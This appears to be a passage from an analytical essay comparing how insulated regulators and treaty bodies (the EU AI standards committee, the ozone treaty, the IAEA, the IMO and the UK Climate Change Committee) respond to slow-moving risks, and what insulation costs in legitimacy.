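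Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed the deadline. In October 2025 the two organisations adopted emergency measures meant to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes how a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The measures also cut the number of stages before publication, and several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

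Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry group on AI quality, gave several reasons for the delay. JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse standards committees Europe has had, and the Commission asked it for standards on subjects where no established practice existed. International standards were of limited help because ISO's main ones on AI management deal largely with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act is about risks to other people. In another post, Smith added that arguments over working methods and who could take part had also delayed the work.

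The EU then changed the law to fit the delay. High-risk rules for stand-alone systems had been due to apply on 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new dates appear in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It also reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points for enforcement. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if standards don't arrive, but the legislators moved the dates instead.

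### Who should decide what is acceptable?

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, and 9% represented civil society. Its count probably understates how many people are involved, since Smith writes of hundreds of experts. Corporate members can't pass a standard alone, because national bodies vote on it, but the committees that decide how each country votes draw on much the same pool of people. Outsiders have found it hard to see how the system works. The European Ombudsman recorded one complainant's attempts to learn from the Commission which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied JTC 21's experts are.

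Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made the main legal criticism in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies, where private organisations would settle questions about people's rights. A firm may in theory ignore the standards and prove compliance another way, but that is expensive and risky, so most will follow them. Consumer groups and unions seldom have the money or technical staff to take part fully, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards.

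Suppose a system for sorting job applications wrongly rejects 6% of qualified men and 9% of qualified women. Engineers can work out how to measure that gap reliably. Whether a three-point gap is acceptable, and how much employers should spend to close it, are political questions. A standards body decides them for everyone if its standard sets a limit, but leaves them to the company selling the system if the standard only describes the test.

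The best defence of the standards bodies starts with how slow the alternative was. Before the EU adopted its present approach in 1985, ministers tried to agree on the technical details of products themselves, and a single directive could take many years. Now legislators decide the aims, engineers work out how to meet them, and the Commission can reject the result. The people who know how to test AI systems mostly work for companies that build or use them, and a committee without these experts could easily write requirements that nobody can meet. Industry experts can also be useful critics, as the two Microsoft researchers were in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG.

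This defence is convincing for test methods and much weaker for limits on acceptable harm. Companies know more than anyone about how often their systems fail, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much failure other people should accept. JTC 21 could handle the measurements while legislators or the Commission set the limits, though those institutions would then have to take the blame for the limits.

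### The courts treat standards as law

The EU's Court of Justice began to treat some of the standards bodies' work as public law, although the bodies remained private. In *James Elliott* (2016), an Irish builder bought stone for the foundations of a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swells when it oxidises, and the floors and walls cracked. The builder paid for the repairs and sued the supplier. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU judges whether they could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone, given that a private body had written it.

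The EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret harmonised standards, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. A private committee prepares the text, but the Commission requests it, supervises the process and gives the result its legal effect. The ruling made standards more accountable, but it gave the Commission a reason to check them much more strictly. Industry groups have since complained that these checks delay the publication of finished standards. The ruling also made harmonised standards harder to reconcile with the Meroni doctrine.

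In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The American charity of that name and an Irish one, Right to Know, had requested them. The Commission had refused because the standards were under copyright, and the EU's lower court had agreed. The Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people need to be able to see the law that applies to them. A job applicant rejected by a high-risk AI system could use the same right to request the relevant standard, once the Commission had published a reference to it.

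The Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted. The question matters to the standards bodies because many of them get part of their income from selling standards. Many European standards also reproduce ISO or IEC text, and in late 2024 those two organisations sued the Commission over the release of standards containing their work.

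## What have global treaty agencies managed on nuclear material, ozone and shipping emissions?

Under worldwide treaties, governments negotiate the rules, vote on changes and carry them out at home, while agency officials mostly advise, inspect and report. These treaties have no equivalent of the European Commission, which gives a harmonised standard its legal force, or of the EU courts, which can interpret it. The agencies for ozone, nuclear material and shipping all depend on governments in this way, but they have had very different results.

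| | Ozone | Nuclear material | Shipping emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the decisive vote? | Two-thirds of countries, with majorities among both rich and developing ones | The IAEA's Board on whether a country broke the rules; the UN Security Council on any penalty | Two-thirds of countries; those with half the world's tonnage can still block |
| Can officials act alone? | They can advise | They can inspect and report | They can advise |
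| Can outsiders measure compliance? | Yes, from trade records and the air itself | Well at declared sites, badly elsewhere | Fuel use yes, the full climate effect of new fuels less easily |
| Are substitutes cheap? | Mostly | No, for a government that wants a bomb | Not yet |

### Ozone: tightening a treaty by vote

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in fridges and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The original text (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

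What made the treaty effective was a rule in Article 2 that lets its members, called parties, tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. It works like this:

1. The secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to agree by consensus. Only as a last resort do they vote, according to the text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry.
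3. The adjustment passes with two-thirds of the parties voting, as long as that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The UN notifies everyone, and six months later the adjustment binds all parties, as the version published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, confirms. Parties that voted against it are bound too.

If 100 developing countries and 50 others vote, an adjustment needs a two-thirds majority of 100 votes. The developing countries could supply all 100, but the adjustment would still fail without the support of at least 26 of the others. The original rule instead protected the big users of CFCs by requiring the two-thirds to represent at least half of total consumption, according to UNEP's earlier text. A 1990 amendment replaced that test with the requirement for a majority in each group.

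The parties to the Montreal Protocol have so far agreed on every adjustment by consensus, but a reluctant government negotiates differently when it knows that the others could outvote it. In June 1990 they tightened the limit for the main CFCs from half of 1986 levels to zero, starting in 2000, according to a compendium by the Marine Mammal Commission, a US government agency. They also agreed to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up, and at that review they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

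The rule covers only substances already on the treaty's lists. Adding one takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Adjustments that the parties adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect for all of them the following August, as the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996) records. For countries that ratified the 1997 amendment after it was already in force, it took effect 90 days after they ratified, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database (1997). The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and don't harm ozone but can trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. The United States took six years to ratify it.

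For listed substances, the parties together amount to a supranational body, but they are hardly insulated, because governments cast the votes and ministers can instruct their delegates however they like.

### The technical panel and the price of substitutes

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires expert assessments at least every four years, and the parties use them when deciding on adjustments. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel judges how quickly each use of a chemical could end. Its members come from industry, universities and government, and many work for companies that use the chemicals, so the panel carries a similar risk of capture to the standards committees. But it assesses only what is technically and economically feasible, and governments decide how much damage to accept.

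Engineers usually found workable alternatives to CFCs, which helped the ozone treaty. Many electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC found that they could use water or skip the cleaning. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, reportedly spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it had substitutes to sell. A fund created in 1990 pays developing countries' extra costs of complying, and the treaty also gave them more time.

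The phase-out of methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to sterilise soil, went much less smoothly than that of CFCs. Californian strawberry growers said they had no affordable alternative, and when the ban for rich countries took effect in 2005, the United States obtained an exemption for more than a third of its 1991 use. The exemptions shrank only gradually over the next decade. The treaty and the voting rule were the same for both chemicals, so the price of substitutes probably explains much of the difference.

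Governments report how much of each ozone-depleting substance they produce, import and export. Scientists can check the global total by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

The ozone layer has responded to treaty controls. In 2025 the Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. At its worst point the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. One year's figure depends partly on the weather, so the long trend is better evidence. The WMO's head said that ozone had been recovering since 2000 and should recover fully within decades, 王 (2026) reported for the Chinese news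 agency Xinhua in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*. However, the monitoring network is shrinking, and the WMO warned that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Losing that ability would also make it harder to detect another illegal factory.

### Nuclear material: what inspectors can count

The IAEA's safeguards are checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept them. The basic method is bookkeeping:

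material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, it should have 120 kg left. If inspectors measure 117 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so a 3 kg gap is worrying but not yet cause for alarm. Measurement error is a bigger problem in large plants. In one that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, or about ten bombs' worth, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

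Iraq exposed a more basic weakness. It belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors. They found all of it there, including in November 1990. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly with an electromagnetic method that the United States had used in the 1940s. Some of this work went on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors didn't enter. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a rushed project to turn the reactor fuel into a bomb between inspections, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

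The inspectors had correctly counted the material Iraq declared, but they had counted only that. The IAEA could in principle ask for a "special inspection" at other sites, but it had never used this power at an undeclared site, and it depended on governments for intelligence about where to look. The scale of the programme became clear only after the war, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq.

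The IAEA's Board of Governors confirmed in 1992 that the agency could inspect undeclared sites. A year later the agency tried to inspect such sites in North Korea, after its samples suggested that the government had made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported this to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider.

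In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that requires countries to declare far more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit other places at 24 hours' notice and take swabs, which may reveal traces of enriched uranium long after the equipment is gone. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. But it is voluntary, so the governments that most need watching can refuse it. Iran applied it for two periods without ever ratifying it.

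### Who acts on what the inspectors find?

IAEA inspectors can choose which declared sites to visit, analyse their samples and write their reports without government approval. This independence makes their findings harder to dismiss than accusations from a rival government. But the agency's officials cannot punish a country. The 35 member states on the IAEA's Board decide whether a country has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions.

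Years can pass between finding a breach and punishing it. An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and had tested a bomb by the time the Council imposed broad sanctions in October 2006. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

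People often propose the IAEA as a model for governing AI, so *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) scores its safeguards on six dimensions taken from political theory.

| Dimension | What it asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can those affected accept the reasons given? | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can someone see what the governed party does, question it and impose consequences? | Strong |
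| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or stop the activity? | Strained |
| Non-domination | Can affected parties contest decisions? | Strained |
| Subsidiarity | Does each level of government have the right tasks? | Strong |
| Institutional resilience | Does the system survive shocks? | Adequate |

Rost gives accountability the top score because inspectors can measure physical things such as centrifuges and isotopes, and the results can go to the Board and the Security Council. Corrigibility scores lower because a country can leave the NPT with 90 days' notice and a veto can block any response. The five permanent members' own nuclear weapons lower the score for non-domination.

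These ratings are one analyst's judgements, as Rost acknowledges, and a second rater might disagree. The "strong" rating for accountability looks especially generous. It describes how well the system holds states to account, not whether the IAEA itself answers to anyone, and Rost concedes that consequences can lag far behind detection. The system would presumably have looked strong before 1991 too, since its weakness could not be seen until someone searched outside the declared sites.

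The IAEA also cannot offer a substitute for nuclear weapons comparable to the cheap replacements for CFCs. It can't supply the bomb or powerful ally that a government needs to deter its neighbours. Civilian needs are easier to meet, because governments can buy low-enriched fuel to generate electricity and the NPT promises help with civilian technology.

### Shipping: a deal that lasted six months

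The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, can amend MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, by "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect unless enough governments object. The IMO used this procedure to cut the sulphur allowed in most ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% in 2020. Refiners could make the cleaner fuel, and shipowners could keep using the old kind if they fitted equipment to clean the exhaust.

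Shipping's greenhouse gas emissions, around 3% of the world's total, are harder to regulate. In 2023 the IMO's members agreed to bring them to net zero by around 2050, with cuts of at least 20% by 2030 and 70% by 2040 compared with 2008 (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026). In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a plan to meet these targets, the Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard with a price on emissions. It was due to take effect 16 months after formal adoption (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025*, 2025).

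The framework covered ships over 5,000 gross tonnage and set two targets for how much greenhouse gas a ship could emit per unit of energy, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) explains. Ships that missed a target would pay into a fund that would reward ships using the cleanest fuels.

In 2028 the easier target would have been 4% below a reference level of 93.3 grams per megajoule, and the stricter one 17% below. A ship that burns 10,000 tonnes of ordinary fuel oil a year uses about 400 million megajoules. If it emitted exactly the reference amount, it would exceed the easier target by about 1,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, charged at $380 a tonne. Its emissions between the two targets, about 4,850 tonnes, would be charged at $100 a tonne. The total would be roughly $1.05 million, or $105 for each tonne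 of fuel.

The United States had walked out of the April talks. In August four members of Trump's cabinet called the plan a "global carbon tax on Americans" (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025) and complained that it would require "expensive fuels unavailable at global scale" (Bloomberg Tax, *Trump Administration Slams UN Climate Framework as a Carbon Tax*, 2025). Days before the adoption meeting in October, the US government threatened sanctions against any country that voted in favour (AFP, *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax*, 2025).

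Adopting the IMO Net-Zero Framework required two-thirds of the voting parties to MARPOL's air-pollution annex, according to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session* (2025). The committee never voted on it, because on 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. That motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions (Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*). Greece and Cyprus, both big shipowning countries, broke with most of the EU and abstained. The Bahamas and Antigua and Barbuda, which had agreed to the deal in April, also abstained. A delegate from the island states said the United States had put heavy pressure on them because they depend on American trade, according to Energy Digital's *Sustainable Alternative Fuels*.

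Even if the vote had succeeded, governments whose ships together make up more than half of registered tonnage could still have overturned the decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Liberia opposed the framework. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, where foreign owners register ships to save money, together have over 40% of the world's tonnage.

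### What has happened since

The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said in May 2026 that the talks were "back on track" but that members had to rebuild trust (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026)). BIMCO (2026), a shipowners' association that observed the September talks, thought that members might no longer all support even the 2023 goals. In late November most governments that spoke still backed the original design, according to University College London researchers cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), but this did not lead to a vote.

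The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not adopt the framework. It produced a three-page outline for a new text, and an American official reportedly repeated the threat of sanctions (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026)). The outline is weaker than the April 2025 deal in several ways, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It replaces the two targets with one, which would split in two at an unspecified date. Companies that miss the target could invest in green shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund.

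Under the new outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would make the rules harder to carry out (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, because the IMO has no inspectors of its own and relies on national authorities to enforce its rules. But waiting for agreement also gives more leverage to the countries most willing to block it. The next one-day session is on 8 April 2027, and the adjourned adoption meeting could resume on 15 October, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*.

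The fuel itself is a larger obstacle than poor measurement. Biofuels more than doubled their share in a year but still made up only 1.2% of reported fuel use. Ships already report their fuel use to the IMO, and Gao finds that, by one measure, the average ship in 2025 emitted 33.1% less carbon for the transport work it could do than in 2008. Certifying how much greenhouse gas a new fuel causes from production to use is harder, and negotiators are still working on it.

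Shipowners mostly want a global rule because they expect differing regional rules otherwise. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents them, was disappointed by the December outcome and said that firms needed certainty before investing billions in ships that run on green fuels. The EU already has its own rules. It has charged ships for carbon through its emissions market since 2024, and since 2025 it has limited the greenhouse gas intensity of the fuel they use on voyages to and from its ports.

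## Is insulation what made the difference?

Governments kept control of both the ozone treaty and the shipping talks. They ended CFC production in rich countries within nine years, but they are still arguing about greenhouse gases from ships. So insulation can't be all that determines whether a body acts against a slow-moving risk. The table compares twelve cases on insulation from governments and on four other conditions that might matter. The ratings are rough, and a different judge could reasonably change several.

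| Case | Insulation | Clear goal? | Easy to measure? | Power to compel? | Cost of acting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, inflation from 2021 | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Late, then strong |
| US Federal Reserve, risky mortgages before 2008 | Strong | No | Partly | Yes | High | Too late |
| Commission, BSE | Medium | No | No | Yes | High | Late |
| Commission, endocrine criteria | Medium | Yes | Disputed | Yes | High | Over four years late |
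| EU chemicals committees, PFAS | Medium | Yes | Poorly | No, advice only | High | Slow |
| CEN-CENELEC, AI standards | Strong, except from industry | No | Poorly | Indirectly | Moderate | Missed deadline |
| NIST, post-quantum cryptography | Weak | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | Low | Early |
| Ozone treaty, CFCs | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | Fast and strong |
| Ozone treaty, methyl bromide | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exemptions | High | Slow |
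| IAEA, Iraq before 1991 | Medium | Yes | Only at declared sites | No | High | Missed the programme |
| IMO, sulphur in fuel | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Strong |
| IMO, greenhouse gases | Weak | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if members agree | High | Not adopted |

Modified crops are missing because people disagree about what success would have looked like.

Acting on CFCs and cryptography required little sacrifice, and both went well. In the eight cases where acting required a large sacrifice, only the ECB ended up acting strongly. The ECB is also the only body in the table that combined strong insulation with a clear goal, good data and the power to compel. The theory of credible commitment predicts this, but it is a single case.

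Twelve cases are too few to isolate one cause. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so at least twenty combinations have no example. The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, inflation is easy to measure and most people want it low, which probably helped persuade governments to insulate central banks. The cases are also famous, and famous cases tend to be either disasters or triumphs.

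Comparing how the same body handled different problems is more informative. The ozone treaty dealt with CFCs quickly and methyl bromide slowly, and the IMO cut sulphur emissions but stalled on greenhouse gases. Insulation was the same for both problems in each case, so the difference must have come from something else, most likely the cost of acting. Before 2008, central banks controlled inflation but allowed the lending boom to continue, and the lack of a clear goal seems to have mattered more than cost in that case.

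### Independence on paper and in practice

*Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall 2017) studied 53 international organisations, most of them working on development, humanitarian aid, health, education or the environment. It measured their performance using ratings that the governments of Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden had produced for their own purposes. Most of the ratings covered results, costs and responsiveness to the people affected.

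Lall then scored how independent each organisation was in practice, using a survey of their heads and their financial accounts. An organisation could earn up to one point on each of six items:

- The staff propose policies.
- The staff draft the budget.
- The staff prepare the governing body's agenda.
- The governing body decides by majority instead of unanimity.
- Some contributions come from donors other than states.
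- The organisation earns some income of its own.

A second score used the same six items but took the answers from the formal rules. The two scores were only weakly correlated (0.35).

After allowing for an organisation's size, age and field offices, each extra point of independence in practice was associated with a performance score about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. An extra point of independence on paper was associated with a score only 0.02 higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results held when Lall controlled for the type of work and for how similarly member states voted at the UN.

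Lall explains this as time inconsistency among states. Governments create an organisation to serve a common interest, then bend its rules when their national interests change, and no court stops them. Under the constitution of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the director-general drafts the programme of work and members can decide most matters by majority. In practice, committees of national delegates write the programme and almost every decision needs consensus. In the FAO's early decades, rich food exporters blocked plans for a global emergency food reserve that might have lowered prices.

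The World Food Programme has similar rules, but its staff use them. During the Cold War they pushed through projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite informal American opposition. Lall attributes this kind of freedom to technical work that outsiders find hard to second-guess, and to close partnerships with charities, firms and other bodies that will defend the organisation.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. Donors may grant more freedom to organisations that already do well. Lall tested for this by using only the part of independence that the technical complexity of the work could predict, and independence was still linked to performance. But the test assumes that technical complexity doesn't help performance in any other way, which Lall concedes nobody can verify. Technical results may be easier to measure, for example, and measurability also seems to help in the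 table of cases.

The index also leaves out terms of office and removal rules, which protect the ECB. A good rating for delivering aid does not prove that an organisation spots slow-moving risks. The index's treatment of voting is debatable too, because it would give a zero to the ozone treaty, whose parties can outvote one another but have never needed to.

A 2009 comparison of environmental bureaucracies, edited by Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner, found that they varied widely in influence despite similar structures, aims and finances. Governments trusted the small ozone secretariat, the permanent staff who serve the ozone treaties, but supervised the climate secretariat so closely that one contributor described it as working in a "straitjacket". Climate policy threatens much larger economic interests. If governments keep tighter control where action costs more, then weak insulation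 is partly a result of high cost, and a simple comparison will overstate insulation's effect.

### Do independent regulators stay independent?

National regulators provide a better test of political interference and capture, because researchers can follow the careers of the people in charge. *Regulation after delegation* (Thatcher 2002) covers regulators of competition, utilities, media and financial markets in Britain, France, Germany and Italy between 1990 and 2001.

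| Heads and members of regulators | Britain | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly linked to a political party | 0% | 46% | 36% | 73% |
| Came from the private sector | 71% | 26% | 8% | 18% |
| Went to the private sector afterwards | 93% | 17% | 60% | 38% |
| Resigned before the end of their term | 15% | 13% | 17% | 15% |

Some of these groups are very small (the German 60% is three people out of five), but politicians interfered less than they could have. They formally dismissed no one in the sample. Senior competition officials served between five and eight years on average, longer than most ministers. German ministers could overturn the cartel office's merger decisions, but did so six times in 27 years.

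The evidence on capture is mixed. Britain's regulators had the weakest ties to political parties but the strongest ties to business, so insulation from politicians did not keep them independent of industry. Competition authorities also blocked very few mergers. Germany's authority rejected 37 of the 15,594 mergers notified to it between 1990 and 2000. Companies may have avoided proposing mergers they expected to be blocked, though Thatcher doubts that large firms are so timid. But firms challenged about 80% of the decisions of Germany's telecommunications and postal regulator in court, which they would be unlikely to do if they controlled it.

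This independence was also less secure than it looked in 2002. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes how national politicians later politicised regulators that they or their predecessors had set up to be independent. The laws that create an agency may protect its independence for a decade and then stop doing so.

### A parliament that bound itself

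The UK's Climate Change Act is the best counterexample to the claim that elected politicians can't commit to a distant goal. Almost every MP who voted in 2008 supported it. The Act set a legally binding emissions target for 2050, which Parliament tightened to net zero in 2019. It also requires "carbon budgets", which each cap the country's total emissions over five years. Parliament must approve each budget about twelve years before it begins.

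The Climate Change Committee, an independent body created by the Act, advises on the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers must reply, and must explain any budget that differs from the advice. The committee gives critics trusted figures but can't give orders, and the decision stays with Parliament.

The UK met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022. This is a good record, but it makes the Act look more effective than it was. The financial crisis and the pandemic cut emissions, and coal power collapsed partly because of a separate tax on carbon.

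The cross-party agreement behind the Act has since broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won a majority. Ward (2025) criticised the pledge in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, had a motion to repeal the Act on the Commons agenda for 2 September 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026). Such motions seldom become law, but they show a party's position.

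The carbon budget process still works for now. The committee recommended cutting emissions to 87% below 1990 levels by 2040 (Carbon Brief, *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help 'cut household costs by £1,400'*, 2025). In June 2026 the Commons approved the Seventh Carbon Budget by a comfortable majority, over opposition from the Conservatives and Reform UK (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*, 2026). The budget covers 2038 to 2042, so the country must hold at least two more general elections before it starts.

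Delivery is the weaker part. That same month the committee found that the government was not cutting emissions fast enough. MPs planned to question its officials in September about a possible weakening of electric car sales targets, according to UK Parliament's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026). Politicians take a much greater political risk when they tell people which car they can buy than when they vote for a 2040 target.

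Still, the Act had survived seven changes of prime minister by then. Sweden's parliament also banned growth-promoting antibiotics two decades before the EU finished doing so. Elected bodies can evidently look ahead, at least while the main parties agree. But a simple majority can repeal the Act, so it is least secure when one of those parties changes its mind, which is the situation insulation is meant for.

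### Bodies that outlive their usefulness

Insulation from governments may also protect an organisation that has stopped doing its job. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, used data from 1948 to 2013 to examine 70 international organisations set up to promote trade among their members. She estimated how much the members would normally trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. She called an organisation a "zombie" if it still met but its members traded less than this estimate. Across the whole period, about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

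Gray found that organisations whose staff had real autonomy were more likely to be alive and less likely to be dead. The link between autonomy and being a zombie was less certain, and in one test it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Organisations did worse if they were based in cities where American diplomats received hardship pay, presumably because good staff didn't want to move there. The zombie label can be unfair. West Africa's economic community, for example, made little progress on trade but became an important peacekeeper.

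Governments do close international organisations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* found that more than a third of those created since 1815 no longer exist. But many linger, and not always because of inertia. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, points out that a dormant body can cheaply preserve legal powers and expertise until governments want them again. She also distinguishes bodies whose members don't want action from those that lack the staff to provide it. The IMO's climate talks seem to lack political demand, which extra staff wouldn't fix, while the PFAS committees seem more short of capacity.

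Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, use "pathologies" for failures that come from an organisation's own bureaucratic culture, such as officials caring more about following rules than about their purpose. Impersonal rules and expertise give these bodies authority but can also make officials unresponsive. They also warn that an organisation cut off from feedback about its results may start to judge itself by its own standards. The Federal Reserve's faith in lenders before 2008 is an example of what can go wrong when experts mostly listen to people who agree with them.

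This seems to contradict Lall, who blames interference by states. Both can be right, because a body can be free from government control and still be open to criticism. The World Food Programme had room to act, but its donors and partners could see whether the food arrived. In the table of cases, insulated bodies seem to do worst where nobody can easily check their results.

### What would settle it?

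The cost of acting best fits the pattern in the table. Bodies with little insulation acted quickly when acting was cheap, and most bodies, insulated or not, hesitated when it was expensive. Insulation seems to make a difference in fewer cases, those where the goal is clear, outsiders can check progress, the body can compel others and governments are tempted to interfere. The ECB's interest rate rises meet all of these conditions, and the IAEA's inspections meet most of them.

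Few supranational regulators have had all of these features, so researchers have little to compare with the ECB. One reason such regulators are rare is that existing institutions guard their own powers. According to *The creation of European regulatory agencies and its limits*, national regulators defended their autonomy and resisted strong European agencies, and the Commission made sure it kept many controls over those it accepted.

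The two explanations make different predictions. If cost is the main cause, regulators should act faster when a substitute becomes cheaper, however independent they are. If insulation is the main cause, they should act faster after gaining protection from governments, even if the cost of acting hasn't changed.

To test this, researchers would need a list of credible warnings from many fields, including those that turned out to be wrong. For each warning, they would need its date, the estimated cost of acting at the time, the date of the first binding rule, and how independent the responsible body was in practice that year. They could then compare each body before and after a reform. The European Environment Agency's case studies supply many of the dates but no consistent measure of independence.

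Researchers would also need to know what the staff had proposed. If the staff drafted a strong rule and governments rejected it, insulation might have helped. It would have made no difference to the Federal Reserve's mortgage rules or the Commission's endocrine criteria, because each body's own leaders delayed them.

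## What does insulation cost in legitimacy and accountability?

Voters can remove a government at the next election if it delays a safety rule for four years, but they had no such direct way to remove the Commission's leaders for delaying the criteria for endocrine disruptors. Defenders of insulation think this matters less than it seems, because elections are only one way for public institutions to gain acceptance.

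Scharpf (2013), in *Political Legitimacy in a Non-optimal Currency Area*, matches input legitimacy to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and output legitimacy to government "for the people". Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, divide throughput, or procedural, legitimacy into accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

Scholars often assume that input and output can make up for each other. Voters may forgive a failed policy if they chose it, and may accept having no say if the results are good. Schmidt and Wood say that good procedure, or throughput, can't make up for bad results or a lack of participation, but bad procedure can discredit both. A central bank that lets inflation reach 10% gains little from publishing good minutes, while one that hits its target can still lose public confidence over a secret meeting.

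### Does regulation need votes?

Majone bases regulators' legitimacy on their results (output) and their procedures (throughput). He thinks they earn their authority through expertise, a narrow goal against which people can judge the results, and a duty to explain their decisions. He considers giving reasons the simplest safeguard, and one that makes other checks possible because critics can challenge the reasons and judges can review them. The founding treaties of the European Communities required their institutions to give reasons at a time when the member states had no such general rule.

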